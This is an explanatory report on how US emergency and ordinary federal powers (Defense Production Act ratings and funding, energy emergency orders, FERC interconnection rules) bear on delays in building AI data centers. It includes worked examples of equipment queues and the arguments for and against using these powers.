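# Emergency government powers over electricity, permits and equipment for AI data centers

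## What delays an AI data center, and which government powers apply?

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. The largest use as much electricity as a city. To build one in the United States, a developer needs land, permits, a power supply and heavy electrical equipment, and several of these take years to get. The federal government has legal powers that can shorten some of the waits. It can move an order to the front of a factory's queue, require a power plant to run, speed up an environmental review or lease out its own land. Congress wrote the oldest of these powers with wars and blackouts in mind. Since January 2025, the Trump administration has applied several of them to energy supply, partly to support AI.

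### How much electricity AI needs

Engineers measure a data center's size by the power it can draw, in megawatts (MW). Quartz (2026) equates a gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW, with the output of a large nuclear power plant. The research institute Epoch AI tracks the biggest sites through satellite images and permits. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the campus that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest in November 2026. The computing hardware there draws about 1,037 MW, compared with an average of about 800 MW for the city of San Diego. Epoch usually adds 20% for cooling and other overheads at an Amazon site, which would put the whole campus above 1.2 GW. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW of computing hardware in 2028, more than double New Carlisle's current figure. Epoch expects about one in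 five of these estimates to be off by more than a factor of 1.4.

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* put the power demand of American AI data centers at around 5 GW in late 2025 and projected 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. Forecasts for 2030 mostly cover data centers of every kind, which use 4% to 5% of US electricity today. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) projects a share of 9.5% to 15.3% in 2030, with a central estimate of 11.8%. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) projects 9% to 17%, a range 60% higher than in its earlier scenarios. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects data center capacity to rise from about 24 GW to 110 GW by 2030, according to Energy Central's *US data center electrical equipment market surges to $65B, reshaping industry dynamics*.

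The Berkeley range is a forecast of demand based on planned shipments of computing equipment. The Department of Energy's *Powering America's AI Future* points out that the range does not directly address whether the power supply can grow to match. The delays below will determine how much of that equipment runs in 2030.

### From empty land to a running campus

A developer planning a one-gigawatt campus chooses the site largely for its access to power. Companies favor Texas, the Midwest and the South, where natural gas is plentiful and regulation is lighter. They care little about distance from users, because a signal crosses the country in milliseconds while a model takes seconds to write an answer. Counties and cities control land use, and farmland usually needs a rezoning vote before anyone can build on it. That vote has no national deadline. It may take a few months where officials want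 the project, but a hostile council can end the project.

Environmental requirements depend on what the developer builds and whether a federal agency is involved. On-site turbines and backup diesel generators need air permits, and the Clean Air Act puts heavier requirements on a facility that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year. Epoch AI calculates that gigawatt-scale diesel generators could reach that limit within hours, so in effect they can serve only as backup. For the largest new sources of pollution in areas that meet air standards, the act gives the permitting agency a year to rule on a complete application. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions. It applies only where a federal agency is involved, for example by leasing land or issuing a permit, so a private campus on private land may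 never trigger it. Since 2023, NEPA has allowed one year for a short assessment and two for a full impact statement, though agencies can extend both.

The next source of delay is interconnection, which covers the studies, agreements and construction needed to connect a large customer or a power plant to the grid. The utility or regional grid operator works out whether its lines can carry the new load and what it must build first. Queues exceed four years in several major markets, according to The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines as data centres strain supply*. The essay *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* estimates that new long-distance lines take about a decade, so a site that depends on one faces a longer wait.

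The grid connection also needs transformers, which raise voltage for long-distance transmission and lower it for the customer, and switchgear, which isolates faults and routes power. Wood Mackenzie's survey for the second quarter of 2025, reported by Power Magazine, found an average wait of 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for the step-up transformers that connect power plants to the grid. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) put the average wait for switchgear at 44 weeks, but by 2026 some suppliers were nearly sold out until 2029.

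Other estimates for transformers spread widely:

- Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* has more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 for the largest.
- The chief executive of Hitachi Energy, the biggest transformer maker, spoke of up to 40 months in S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026).
- The Next Web reports three to five years for the biggest units.

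Estimates of transformer wait times vary partly because they mix sizes and regions. Some sources also still present the 128-week average as current. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), for example, does so, but the figure matches the 2025 survey and so cannot show whether waits have eased since. An American buyer can reasonably expect to wait two to three years for a typical large transformer, and longer for the very largest.

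The causes of the transformer shortage are slow to fix. The Department of Energy blames dependence on imported components, limited domestic production and excessive customization. Wood Mackenzie estimates that imports supply about 80% of large high-voltage transformers (E&E News, *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs*), which limits what an order to American factories can achieve. New plants are coming, including one that Hitachi Energy plans to open in Virginia in 2028. But researchers at Johns Hopkins University expect supplies of transformers and other grid equipment to fall well behind demand as early as 2027, with acute shortages by 2030 (Trapnell, 2026, *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*).

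A developer can try to avoid the grid queue by generating power on site, usually with gas turbines, but turbines also have a long wait. GE Vernova's backlog reached 116 GW in mid-2026, and the company was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). The training company EUCI reported that Siemens Energy quotes a wait of about three years and expects to deliver 15 to 16 GW of turbines in 2026. S&P Global put the Siemens Energy backlog at about 60 GW, nearly four years of output at that rate. Some of the industry's backlog may not reflect real demand, because buyers place duplicate orders with several suppliers.

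Construction is quick by comparison. In Epoch AI's data, the time from the start of construction to operation ranges from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, was planned to reach 1.2 GW in about two years and had some 3,000 workers on site in July 2025. xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days after being told it would take two years. Chips are installed last. Epoch AI assumes 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, including interior work, server rack installation and networking.

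### The critical path

Once a developer controls a site, it can apply for permits, request grid studies and order equipment at the same time, and construction usually overlaps with the wait for equipment. Other steps have a fixed order. Grid upgrades follow the grid study, and server racks can't run until the building has a roof, cooling and power. Some buyers order or reserve the equipment with the longest waits before they have a project. According to Global Data Center Hub, Chevron ordered seven large turbines about two years before it signed the agreement to sell their electricity to Microsoft. Utilities now pay to reserve factory slots for projects that no regulator has approved.

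The critical path is the chain of dependent steps that sets a project's finishing date. Suppose the building and the transformer order start on the same day:

- Building 24 months, transformer 30 months: power flows in month 30.
- Building 12 months, transformer 30 months: power still flows in month 30.

Halving the construction time did not open the campus any sooner, because it still had to wait 30 months for transformers. If the transformer wait is cut to 18 months instead, the campus opens in month 24. That is only six months earlier, even though the wait is 12 months shorter, because construction now finishes after the transformers arrive.

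The industry calls the time between deciding to build a data center and getting electricity "time to power", and the step that determines it differs from site to site. A company that reserved its transformers in 2024 may be waiting only for the grid operator, while a newcomer with an easy grid connection may be waiting only for a transformer. Abilene's developers planned to start on gas turbines at the site and connect to the grid later, so the first buildings would not have to wait for a grid connection but the rest would. A government power that shortens one project by a year may therefore not speed up another project nearby.

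### Which power fits which delay

The table matches each delay to the main federal power aimed at it. The last column, which matters most, shows whether that power creates capacity, by adding a factory, power plant or usable site, or reorders a queue. Reordering a queue changes who gets the next transformer but not how many transformers there are.

| Delay | Power aimed at it | Who holds it | Creates capacity or reorders a queue? |
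|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a site | Leasing federal or military land | Departments of Energy, Defense and the Interior | Creates sites, but no electricity by itself |
| Local zoning | No general federal override on private land | Counties, cities and states | Neither |
| Federal environmental review and permits | Emergency procedures and exemptions | The agency that issues the permit or lease | Neither; shortens or removes a step |
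| Grid study and connection | Federal rules for connecting large loads | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) | Mostly speeds or reorders the queue |
| Too little electricity at peak hours | Emergency orders under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act | Department of Energy | Neither; makes more use of existing plants |
| Waits for transformers, switchgear and turbines | Priority ratings under the Defense Production Act, which oblige a supplier to fill marked orders first | The president, who has delegated the power to several departments | Reorders |
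| Too few equipment factories | Purchases and subsidies under section 303 of the same act | The president, acting largely through the Department of Energy | Creates capacity, slowly |
| Too few power plants | Federal loans, an ordinary power rather than an emergency one | Department of Energy | Creates capacity, slowly |
| Construction and chip installation | Priority ratings for materials and chips, but not for employment contracts | As for other rated orders | Reorders |

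Reordering deliveries can still matter a great deal to whoever moves up. The federal government can get one AI campus running sooner by redirecting a transformer from a housing development or a rival's campus, but this adds to the country's computing capacity only to the extent that the favored campus would use the transformer sooner or better.

The powers that create capacity are slow, and the emergency ones have little funding. In April 2026 President Trump issued determinations under section 303 of the Defense Production Act covering grid equipment, gas transmission and other parts of the energy supply. An advocate at the Center for Biological Diversity told Utility Dive that about $323 million remained in the Act's fund for the fiscal year. By comparison, Hitachi Energy alone has committed more than $1 billion to American production. The White House pointed to further money from the 2025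 budget law, but ordinary federal lending is much larger. In February 2026 the Department of Energy closed a single $26.5 billion loan package for two southern utilities, meant to add more than 16 GW to the grid.

### What counts as an emergency

American law has no single definition of an emergency. Each statute sets its own test, and meeting one does not satisfy the others.

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets the president declare a national emergency but does not define the term. A declaration gives him only the emergency powers that Congress has written into other statutes, and he must name the provisions he is using. It lapses after a year unless he renews it.

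President Trump used this act on 20 January 2025, when Executive Order 14156 declared a national energy emergency. The order told agencies to use any lawful emergency authorities they had to speed the leasing, siting, production, transport and generation of energy. It activated a military construction statute and told the Army Corps of Engineers and the wildlife agencies to use their existing emergency procedures for permits and endangered species. It also asked agencies to recommend uses of the Defense Production Act where they saw a need. The order defines energy as oil, gas, coal, uranium, biofuels, geothermal heat, hydropower and critical minerals, which leaves out wind, solar and data centers. It therefore applies more easily to a gas plant or pipeline that feeds a data center campus than to the campus.

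Even a gas plant must still meet the Army Corps of Engineers' existing test for emergency permitting. The Corps' regulations reserve it for cases where waiting for a normal permit would mean an unacceptable hazard to life, a significant loss of property, or an immediate and unforeseen economic hardship. Demand growth that forecasters predicted years ahead is hard to call "unforeseen", and a presidential declaration does not change the regulation.

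Section 202(c) needs no presidential declaration. The Secretary of Energy must find that an emergency exists, and the causes listed in the statute include a sudden increase in demand and a shortage of electricity or of plants to generate it. Section 303 of the Defense Production Act requires findings about the industry the president wants to support, but he may waive them during a declared national emergency, so Executive Order 14156 has some direct use there. Priority ratings do not require an emergency. The main test is whether an order promotes the national defense, a term Congress has expanded to include energy production and the protection of critical infrastructure. Officials who wanted to move an AI company's transformer order up the queue would start from that definition.

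## Can the government put data centers first in line for equipment?

The Defense Production Act (DPA) gives the president two ways to deal with an equipment shortage. Under Title I, he can require a factory to fill certain orders before others. Under Title III, he can pay for more production through loans, purchases and subsidies. The Defense Department places roughly 300,000 priority orders a year, but as of early December 2026 there is no public record of the government giving this priority to a commercial AI data center. Officials would find it easier to justify priority for the turbines and transformers that power a data center than for the computers inside it.

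The Act is narrower today than it was in 1950. According to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let four of its seven titles expire in 1953, including the powers to requisition property and to set prices and wages. The government can still require a factory to serve some customers before others, but it cannot use the Act to take over the factory.

### Who can get a priority rating

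A priority rating is a code on a purchase order. To use one, a company needs authority from a federal department, and the order must support a program that an official has found necessary or appropriate for the national defense. *Priorities and Allocation Program* (2026), a Department of Energy (DOE) directive of 5 August, sets out the procedure for energy. The Secretary of Defense, Energy or Homeland Security can make the finding, called a program determination, for activities in their own department's field. DOE's field covers energy production and construction, distribution and use, and directly related activities.

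A DOE office that wants a rating sends its request through its head of contracting to the department's emergency response office, which approves or rejects it. The requesting office must supply supporting documents, and the department's lawyers must agree. Contractors can then put the rating on their purchase orders. The companies that run DOE's national laboratories can also receive this authority, so a government supercomputer can get a rating more easily than a commercial data center.

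A private developer can apply to DOE under a separate regulation for projects that increase the energy supply. The application describes the project, the equipment it needs and the efforts the developer has already made to buy that equipment normally. The legal basis is section 101(c) of the Act, which requires two findings:

- The equipment, materials or services are scarce, critical and essential to producing, transporting or conserving energy, or to building or maintaining energy facilities.
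- The work cannot reasonably go ahead without the priority power.

A gas plant waiting for a turbine could meet both conditions, but a building full of AI chips could not, because it uses energy rather than supplying it. The campus substation is harder to classify because it is an energy facility in the ordinary sense but adds nothing to the national energy supply if it serves a single customer.

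An official who wanted to help the campus anyway would probably turn to section 101(a), which requires only that the order promote the national defense. DOE's authority there extends to energy "use", which could in principle include a data center. A utility that lost its place in the queue would object that this reading covers every large electricity customer in the country. No such rating is on record, and no court has ruled on the question. The legal case would be much stronger if the Defense Department designated a military AI program and the campus worked mainly for it.

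The government can also go beyond individual orders and control a material's distribution across the whole civilian market. To do so, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to the national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting civilian supply. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) presents these findings as a condition on all of Title I, but the statute requires them only for control of the civilian market. Under DOE's directive, any request to allocate materials this way is "extraordinary" and goes to the department's senior leadership.

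### Who decides, and for how long

Until March 2026, DOE and the Department of Commerce shared the section 101(c) power. DOE decided whether equipment was critical to the energy supply, and Commerce decided whether to use the power in a particular case. On 13 March, President Trump's Executive Order 14391, *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (White House, 2026), allowed each department to act independently. On 8 September, a second White House order with the same title (2026) gave the Interior Department the same power.

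The March order removed one department's approval from a section 101(c) case, which may save some weeks of paperwork, but it did not make any new kind of project eligible. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* describes the order as an extension of Title I authority to DOE, but DOE had already held the broader section 101(a) power over energy since 2012. Three departments can now act alone, which increases the risk that they will issue competing ratings to the same factory. The September order sends energy disputes between DOE and Interior to a White House energy council.

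An AI data center could have a rating without any public record of it. Ratings appear on private purchase orders, and DOE's directive provides for reports to Congress and other agencies but not for a public list. A few rated orders could go unnoticed, but dozens would probably draw attention because utilities whose transformers arrived late would ask why.

The Act may not last much longer in its present form. Congress extended it to 11 December 2026 in a stopgap funding law, which the president signed on 2 September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. This was the third short extension since November 2025. If Congress does not extend it again by the December date, Title I and Title III will lapse, as they did from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in the autumn of 2025. During the Gulf War the government kept military orders moving under other laws,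 but those laws serve the armed forces and would not help a commercial data center.

### What happens at the factory

Commerce Department regulations govern rated orders for industrial equipment such as transformers. There are two grades. A DX rating is for programs of the highest national priority, such as the Navy's Columbia-class missile submarines, and DO is for every other approved program. A DX order goes ahead of a DO order, and both go ahead of unrated orders. The process has four steps:

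1. The buyer sends an order with the rating, a required delivery date, a signature and a statement that the order is for national defense use.
2. The supplier accepts or rejects it in writing, within 15 working days for a DO order or 10 for a DX order.
3. The supplier reschedules other work if it cannot otherwise meet the delivery date. If it can meet the date without moving anyone, the other customers keep their places.
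4. The supplier puts the same rating on its own orders for the parts and materials it needs, and its suppliers do the same.

The fourth step matters for transformers because the delay often starts further up the supply chain. A transformer factory with a free production slot may still be waiting for electrical steel or the insulated bushings that carry current into the tank. A rating would not help much if it bound the factory but not the steel mill.

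A supplier cannot refuse a rated order just because it has promised the slot to another customer. It must refuse if it cannot meet the delivery date even after postponing its unrated orders, but it must then offer the earliest date it can meet. It must also refuse a DO order that would delay other rated orders it has already accepted. It may refuse a buyer who will not accept its normal prices and payment terms, or an order for something it does not make. A willful violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison.

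The supplier may not charge a rated customer more than it charges others for comparable work. An AI company with a rating would therefore get the earlier slot at the ordinary price, even if it would have paid much more.

Moving one customer ahead means breaking promises to others, so Congress protected suppliers from the resulting lawsuits. Section 707 of the Act bars damages for anything that results directly or indirectly from obeying an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Eastern Air Lines sued McDonnell Douglas over jets that arrived late during the Vietnam War, and a jury awarded it about $25 million. In 1976 a federal appeals court threw out the award and accepted that military priorities could excuse the delays, even where officials had requested priority informally. Section 707 remains in force if the rest of the Act lapses. The Congressional Research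 Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists it among the few provisions with no expiry date.

A utility whose transformer arrives late because another order was put first cannot recover its losses from the manufacturer, and section 707 gives nobody a right to compensation from the government. The Supreme Court confirmed in 1996, in a case about Agent Orange, that the section provides immunity for suppliers, not reimbursement.

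### A worked example

Suppose a factory makes 100 large transformers a year and has 200 orders in its queue, so a new customer waits two years. The last 30 orders are for AI campuses. The government rates them and asks for delivery as soon as possible. If the factory can switch immediately, the deliveries change as follows:

| Customers | Delivery before the ratings | Delivery after the ratings | Change |
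|---|---|---|---|
| 30 AI campuses | Months 20.4 to 24 | Months 0 to 3.6 | 20.4 months sooner |
| 170 other buyers | Months 0 to 20.4 | Months 3.6 to 24 | 3.6 months later |

Each AI campus moves ahead of 170 other buyers, and each of those buyers falls back 30 places. In total, the campuses gain 5,100 places and the other buyers lose the same number, while the factory still makes 200 transformers in two years.

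Ratings appeal to a government with a short list of favored projects because each campus gains a lot while each of the other buyers loses only a modest amount. But a delay of three or four months can be serious for a utility that needs to replace a failed transformer or connect a new power plant. Some of the delayed buyers may be building the power plants that the AI campuses will need.

A campus also gains the full 20 months only if the transformer is the last thing it is waiting for. If its building needs another two years of work, the rating won't help it open any sooner.

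Real factories are less flexible than this one. Manufacturers design most large transformers for a particular substation, so a rated customer usually cannot take a half-finished unit meant for someone else. The factory has to finish the design and obtain the materials before building the new one. The actual gain would therefore be smaller than 20 months, and largest for standard equipment such as common types of switchgear.

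### What happens when everyone has priority

In the same factory, if officials rate 100 orders instead of 30, the last rated customer waits a year. If they rate all 200, no order has priority over the others, and the factory goes back to filling orders by delivery date.

The United States had this problem during the Second World War. In 1940, military procurement officials graded orders from A-1 to A-10. So many orders received the top grade that officials divided it into ten, from A-1-a to A-1-j. A-1-a soon became overcrowded too, and in 1942 they added AA and AAA above it. A high rating allowed a contractor to look for steel but did not guarantee that any was left. Each agency had good reason to ask for a better grade, because its own program would fall behind without one, while the delays it caused fell on other programs.

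The government solved the problem by rationing materials instead of adding more grades. Under the Controlled Materials Plan, which it announced in November 1942 and phased in during 1943, officials estimated the supply of steel, copper and aluminum and gave each agency a fixed quantity to divide among its contractors. An agency that wanted more tanks had to give up something else. The plan worked much better than the ratings, but it required a large staff, detailed reports from thousands of companies and a public that accepted wartime controls.

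A modern program for AI would face the same pressure well before it reached wartime scale. If the government gave priority ratings to transformer orders for AI campuses, then hospitals, military bases and the power plants that serve the campuses would have strong claims to ratings too. Ratings can help a few dozen projects, but several hundred would require something closer to the 1943 system.

Ratings worked quickly in the California energy crisis. In January 2001 the utility PG&E was close to bankruptcy, and gas suppliers were refusing to sell to it because they doubted it would pay. On 19 January President Clinton invoked the DPA, along with a natural gas law, and DOE ordered suppliers to keep selling. President Bush's administration extended the orders until 7 February. In the meantime PG&E got permission to pledge the money its gas customers owed it as security for new purchases. It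 still filed for bankruptcy in April, but its gas customers kept their supply.

The gas and pipelines already existed, and the obstacle was commercial, so a legal order could remove it within a day. A transformer shortage is different because much of the equipment buyers want has not been built yet. The closest equivalent for AI data centers would be a finished transformer sitting in a yard while its owner waits for a delayed project, which a government order could redirect immediately.

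### Factories outside the United States

Ratings bind only companies under American jurisdiction, so a factory in South Korea or Germany can ignore them. The United States imports about 80% of its large high-voltage transformers. It has agreements with a number of allies to help with each other's priority orders, but most are voluntary and cover defense needs. Canada can back American ratings with its own defense production law. A foreign government would probably agree to move up parts for a fighter jet, but it has much less reason to delay its own utilities' orders for an American AI company.

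Foreign ownership does not matter if the factory is in the United States. Hitachi Energy is Japanese-owned, but its planned Virginia plant would have to accept rated orders like any other U.S. plant. An American importer would also have to follow a rating for the equipment it sells, although it could not force its foreign supplier to work faster. Ratings are more effective for gas turbines, because GE Vernova builds its large models in South Carolina. They have limited effect on the supply of the most advanced AI chips, which come mostly from Taiwan.

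If the government relied heavily on domestic factories for rated transformers, the displaced American buyers would look for replacements abroad and join the foreign queues that other AI companies are already using. A rating at one factory can therefore delay another AI project's order at a different factory.

### Paying for more factories

Title III of the Act is slower than Title I, but it can increase the number of transformers. It lets the government guarantee private loans (section 301), lend directly (section 302), and make purchases, commit to purchases and provide subsidies (section 303).

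Purchase commitments suit the transformer shortage well. A manufacturer may hesitate to build a new factory because AI demand could collapse before the factory pays for itself. The government could promise to buy, say, 50 transformers a year for five years at an agreed price if nobody else wants them. If demand stays high, private customers buy the transformers and the government spends very little. If demand collapses, the government ends up with a reserve, which would be useful only if the transformers were standard models that fit many substations. The commitment should therefore specify a common design.

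Congress put several limits on this spending. Before the government uses section 303, the president must determine that the product is essential to the national defense, that industry cannot provide it in time without help, and that section 303 is the most practical solution. Spending more than $50 million on one shortage requires an act of Congress. The fund that pays for Title III may not carry more than $750 million in uncommitted money from one year to the next. The president can waive the section 303 requirements in a national emergency or to prevent a shortage that would severely harm national defense.

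President Trump issued five determinations under section 303 on 20 April 2026, covering grid equipment, large-scale energy infrastructure, natural gas, coal and coal-fired power, and petroleum. The White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026) on grid equipment includes transformers, circuit breakers, substations and electrical steel. The president makes each of the required findings but also waives the requirements, relying on the national energy emergency. The waiver lets DOE spend more than $50 million on the shortage without going back to Congress.

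The link to AI is clearest in the coal determination. *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy*, by the law firm Foley & Lardner, notes that the White House connected coal power to the electricity demand of new technologies such as AI. The firm also stresses that the determinations do not require companies to do anything. They allow DOE to spend money, and their effect depends on how much it has.

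DOE had no projects, budget or timetable to announce in April. ENR's *Trump Taps Defense Production Act to Address Grid Equipment, Energy Project Bottlenecks* contrasted this with the Biden administration's program for heat pump factories, which had $250 million and application deadlines.

The earlier administration's record on transformers was no better, however. President Biden issued a determination on transformers and grid components in June 2022, along with separate ones on heat pumps, solar panels and other energy technologies. Heat pumps received the $250 million, and DOE never opened a comparable DPA program for transformers. Without money, the transformer determination had produced no new factories by the time President Trump made much the same finding about much the same shortage four years later.

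### Where the money went

DOE now has some money to spend. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) traces it to the budget law of July 2025, in which Republicans set aside $1 billion for DPA purchases until 30 September 2027. The law does not specify how to divide the money. Roll Call lists most of the energy projects announced by October 2026, and the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) adds the sum for refineries:

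| Project | Amount announced |
|---|---|
| Upgrades to 13 coal-fired power plants | Up to $425 million |
| Oil refineries | Up to $150 million |
| Coal export terminal in Oakland, California | Up to $75 million |
| Power lines in Virginia and West Virginia | Up to $50 million |
| Constitution gas pipeline, Pennsylvania to New York | $42 million |

These amounts add up to $742 million. Only the power lines, about 7% of the total, fall under the grid determination. None of the five projects is a transformer factory.

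The power line project should still help. Appalachian Power, the utility that will receive most of the money, expects to upgrade 14 miles of lines around Lynchburg, Virginia. For a fairly small sum, the whole project should add about 290 megawatts of transmission capacity within two years, about a quarter of what Amazon's New Carlisle campus can draw. The capacity is for all the utility's customers, so a data center would have to compete for it.

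The coal funding may help AI indirectly by keeping old plants available when demand is high. The refineries and the export terminal will do almost nothing for data centers, which run on electricity from the grid or from gas turbines.

Little money is left for transformer factories. If all of the announced money comes from the $1 billion, at most $258 million remains. The Federation of American Scientists warned in April that the Pentagon might already have committed part of the $1 billion to MP Materials, a mining company that produces rare earths for magnets. By comparison, Congress gave DOE $375 million for fiscal year 2026 to strengthen the domestic supply of transformers and grid components. This ordinary funding required no emergency and is more than seven times the DPA money for power lines.

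The Defense Department has asked for far more, about $30.4 billion in DPA funding for the 2027 fiscal year. The Congressional Research Service lists the largest items as critical chemicals ($6.8 billion), strategic materials ($6.4 billion) and missiles and munitions ($5.6 billion). Some of the rest could reach DOE. But about $30 billion of the request depends on a special budget bill that can pass the Senate with a simple majority. Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense spending subcommittee, thought Congress had run out of time to pass one, according to a late November report (Beinart 2026, *Coons*).

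Even with enough money, Title III would not shorten equipment waits in 2026 or 2027. A new transformer factory takes about three years to build and staff. Expanding an existing factory is quicker but still requires trained workers and electrical steel. If DOE signed a commitment in early 2027, it would mainly help campuses that open around 2030.

### Restrictions on foreign equipment

In August 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14421, which restricts foreign grid equipment. Such restrictions are meant to protect against a foreign government that could tamper with the electronics controlling a substation or cut off supplies during a conflict. Over several years, they may also encourage manufacturers to build factories in the United States, which is the aim of the April determination.

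In the short run, though, the order may lengthen the waits that the determination is supposed to reduce. Most large transformers come from abroad, and buyers who lose a foreign supplier will have to join another manufacturer's queue. At a factory that makes 100 transformers a year, every 25 extra orders add three months to the next customer's wait.

The size of this effect depends on which countries and parts the government excludes. Limits on Chinese transformers alone would leave buyers with South Korea and Mexico, which supply far more large transformers to the American market than China does. Limits on components would do more damage, because American factories also depend on imported parts and would slow down along with their foreign competitors. Uncertainty can also cause delays, since a utility that does not know whether it may install a foreign transformer in 2028 will hesitate to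 order one today.

### Is this a proper use of the Act?

Supporters of ratings have a reasonable case. Manufacturers mostly serve customers in the order they signed contracts, which may not reflect what the country needs most. Suppose a shopping center will receive a transformer next month while a military AI project waits two years for one. The manufacturer cannot easily give the project the shopping center's transformer, because the shopping center could sue. A rating, together with the liability protection, makes the switch possible within weeks, and no other federal power can do this across a whole supply chain.

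The case for Title III rests on manufacturers' reluctance to expand. The Federation of American Scientists argues that federal support can reduce the risk of building new factories and correct market failures that leave the grid short of equipment. This argument is stronger than the one for ratings because everyone in the queue benefits from a new factory.

Colin Grabow of the libertarian Cato Institute takes the opposite view, objecting in *The Defense Production Act* (2026) that a law for wartime mobilization has become a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". He blames administrations of both parties for using an ever wider definition of national defense to subsidize the industries they favor.

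The spending in 2026 gives his objection considerable support. A coal export terminal has only a loose connection to American defense. Roll Call also found that officials announced several of the October projects alongside Republican candidates in competitive races, weeks before the midterm elections. The law gave DOE no criteria that would have prevented politics from deciding the awards, though the announcements don't prove that it did.

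Grabow's objection has less force against help for transformer production. Transformers are scarce, foreign suppliers dominate the market, and military bases depend on the same grid as everyone else. Ratings for commercial AI campuses would be much harder to defend. AI companies are among the richest buyers in the market, so they can pay manufacturers to expand, reserve slots years ahead, or buy a place in line from another customer who agrees to wait. A rating would give them that place at the ordinary price, without compensating the other customer. A rating would make sense for a specific defense project that money alone cannot speed up, but not as a general policy for AI.

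In April 2026 a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend the Act until 2031 and allow the government to use its priority power only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. By August the Senate had no matching bill. The new condition would do little to restrain the current administration, because the national energy emergency declared in January 2025 would satisfy it for as long as the president keeps renewing the declaration. The bill would also loosen the limits on Title III. It would raise the amount of uncommitted money the fund may hold from $750 million to $2 billion and let the government spend more than the threshold on a single shortage without an act of Congress.

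## Can the government order the grid to connect data centers faster?

The federal government can order grid operators to study data centers faster and to offer them connections that can be interrupted when power is short. Outside an emergency, it cannot order a utility to serve a particular data center, and even with an order, any new substations or power lines must still be built. The main regulator, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), oversees interstate transmission and wholesale electricity sales. In June 2026 it told all six regional grid operators under its authority to defend or change their rules for large customers. Most of the new rules were still proposals in early December, so they have had little chance to speed up projects.

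### How a large customer gets connected

Engineers call anything that draws electricity a "load". Procedures differ between utilities, but a large load generally goes through five steps:

1. **Request.** The developer asks the local utility for a certain number of megawatts at a given site and date.
2. **Study.** The utility models its network with the new load added, and the regional operator checks the wider grid. Engineers look for lines and transformers that would overload in the worst hours of the year, including hours when another line has failed.
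3. **Upgrades.** The study produces a list of equipment to add. Some of it, such as the campus substation, serves only the data center. The rest, called network upgrades, strengthens lines that everyone uses.
4. **Cost allocation.** The developer normally pays for its own substation and connecting line. Utilities have usually spread network upgrades across all their customers.
5. **Construction and energizing.** The utility builds the equipment, tests it and switches on the power, often in stages as the buildings fill up.

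Deciding who pays causes the most political trouble. If a utility spends $400 million on shared lines for a data center campus that never opens, its other customers may have to pay for the lines.

PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, has a queue for power plants but not for loads such as data centers. Utilities tell PJM which large loads they expect, and PJM adds the credible ones to its long-term forecast, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026). Planners then use the forecast to decide which lines and power plants the region needs.

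### Why speculative requests slow the real ones

Asking for a connection costs little compared with building a data center, so developers often ask several utilities for power and build wherever they get it first. Others secure a place in line hoping to sell the site. By late 2025, large customers had asked the operator of the main Texas grid for more than 200 GW, while demand on its whole system had peaked at about 85 GW in 2023.

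Suppose a line has room for another 1,000 MW. Ten developers each ask for 300 MW, but only three of them will build. Those three need 900 MW, which would fit. The utility cannot tell which three are serious, so it studies all 3,000 MW and concludes that it needs a new line. The three real projects face years of waiting for a line they don't need. When the other developers drop out, the utility has to redo the study.

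A recent case in PJM suggests how much demand forecasts can change. The grid operator planned an emergency purchase of 6,800 MW from new power plants, mostly to cover data center growth. Analysts cited in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) say that target could fall by about 90%, to as little as 630 MW, after utilities lowered their large-load forecasts. Some of the missing demand may still arrive later, but either way PJM nearly bought far more power than it now expects to need.

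The usual remedy is to make developers show that they are serious. PJM now requires its utilities to ask customers whether they have made duplicate requests elsewhere, and it expects firm commitments for the early years of the forecast. Fees alone won't do much, and a binding promise to pay for the upgrades is a much better test. New England's grid operator has proposed a $50,000 application fee and a $150,000 study deposit, according to Headwaters Wire's *ISO New England files FERC proposal for large loads like data centers* (2026), but a developer planning a multibillion-dollar campus could easily pay that in ten places.

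### Who has authority over the connection

The Federal Power Act divides authority over electricity between FERC and the states. FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales (sales to companies that resell the power). States regulate local distribution and retail sales to final customers. They also control where power lines and data centers can be built, which gives them and their towns a separate way to stop a project.

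Data centers fall under both state and federal authority. States have traditionally handled their connections because data centers are retail customers, but a gigawatt campus connects directly to the high-voltage grid and can force upgrades across several states. According to the law firm analysis *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (Wilson and Li, 2026), FERC's June 2026 orders claimed exclusive federal authority over the terms of transmission service for large loads, the studies behind that service, and the resulting network upgrades. FERC left the states to decide retail terms, siting, and which company may serve a customer.

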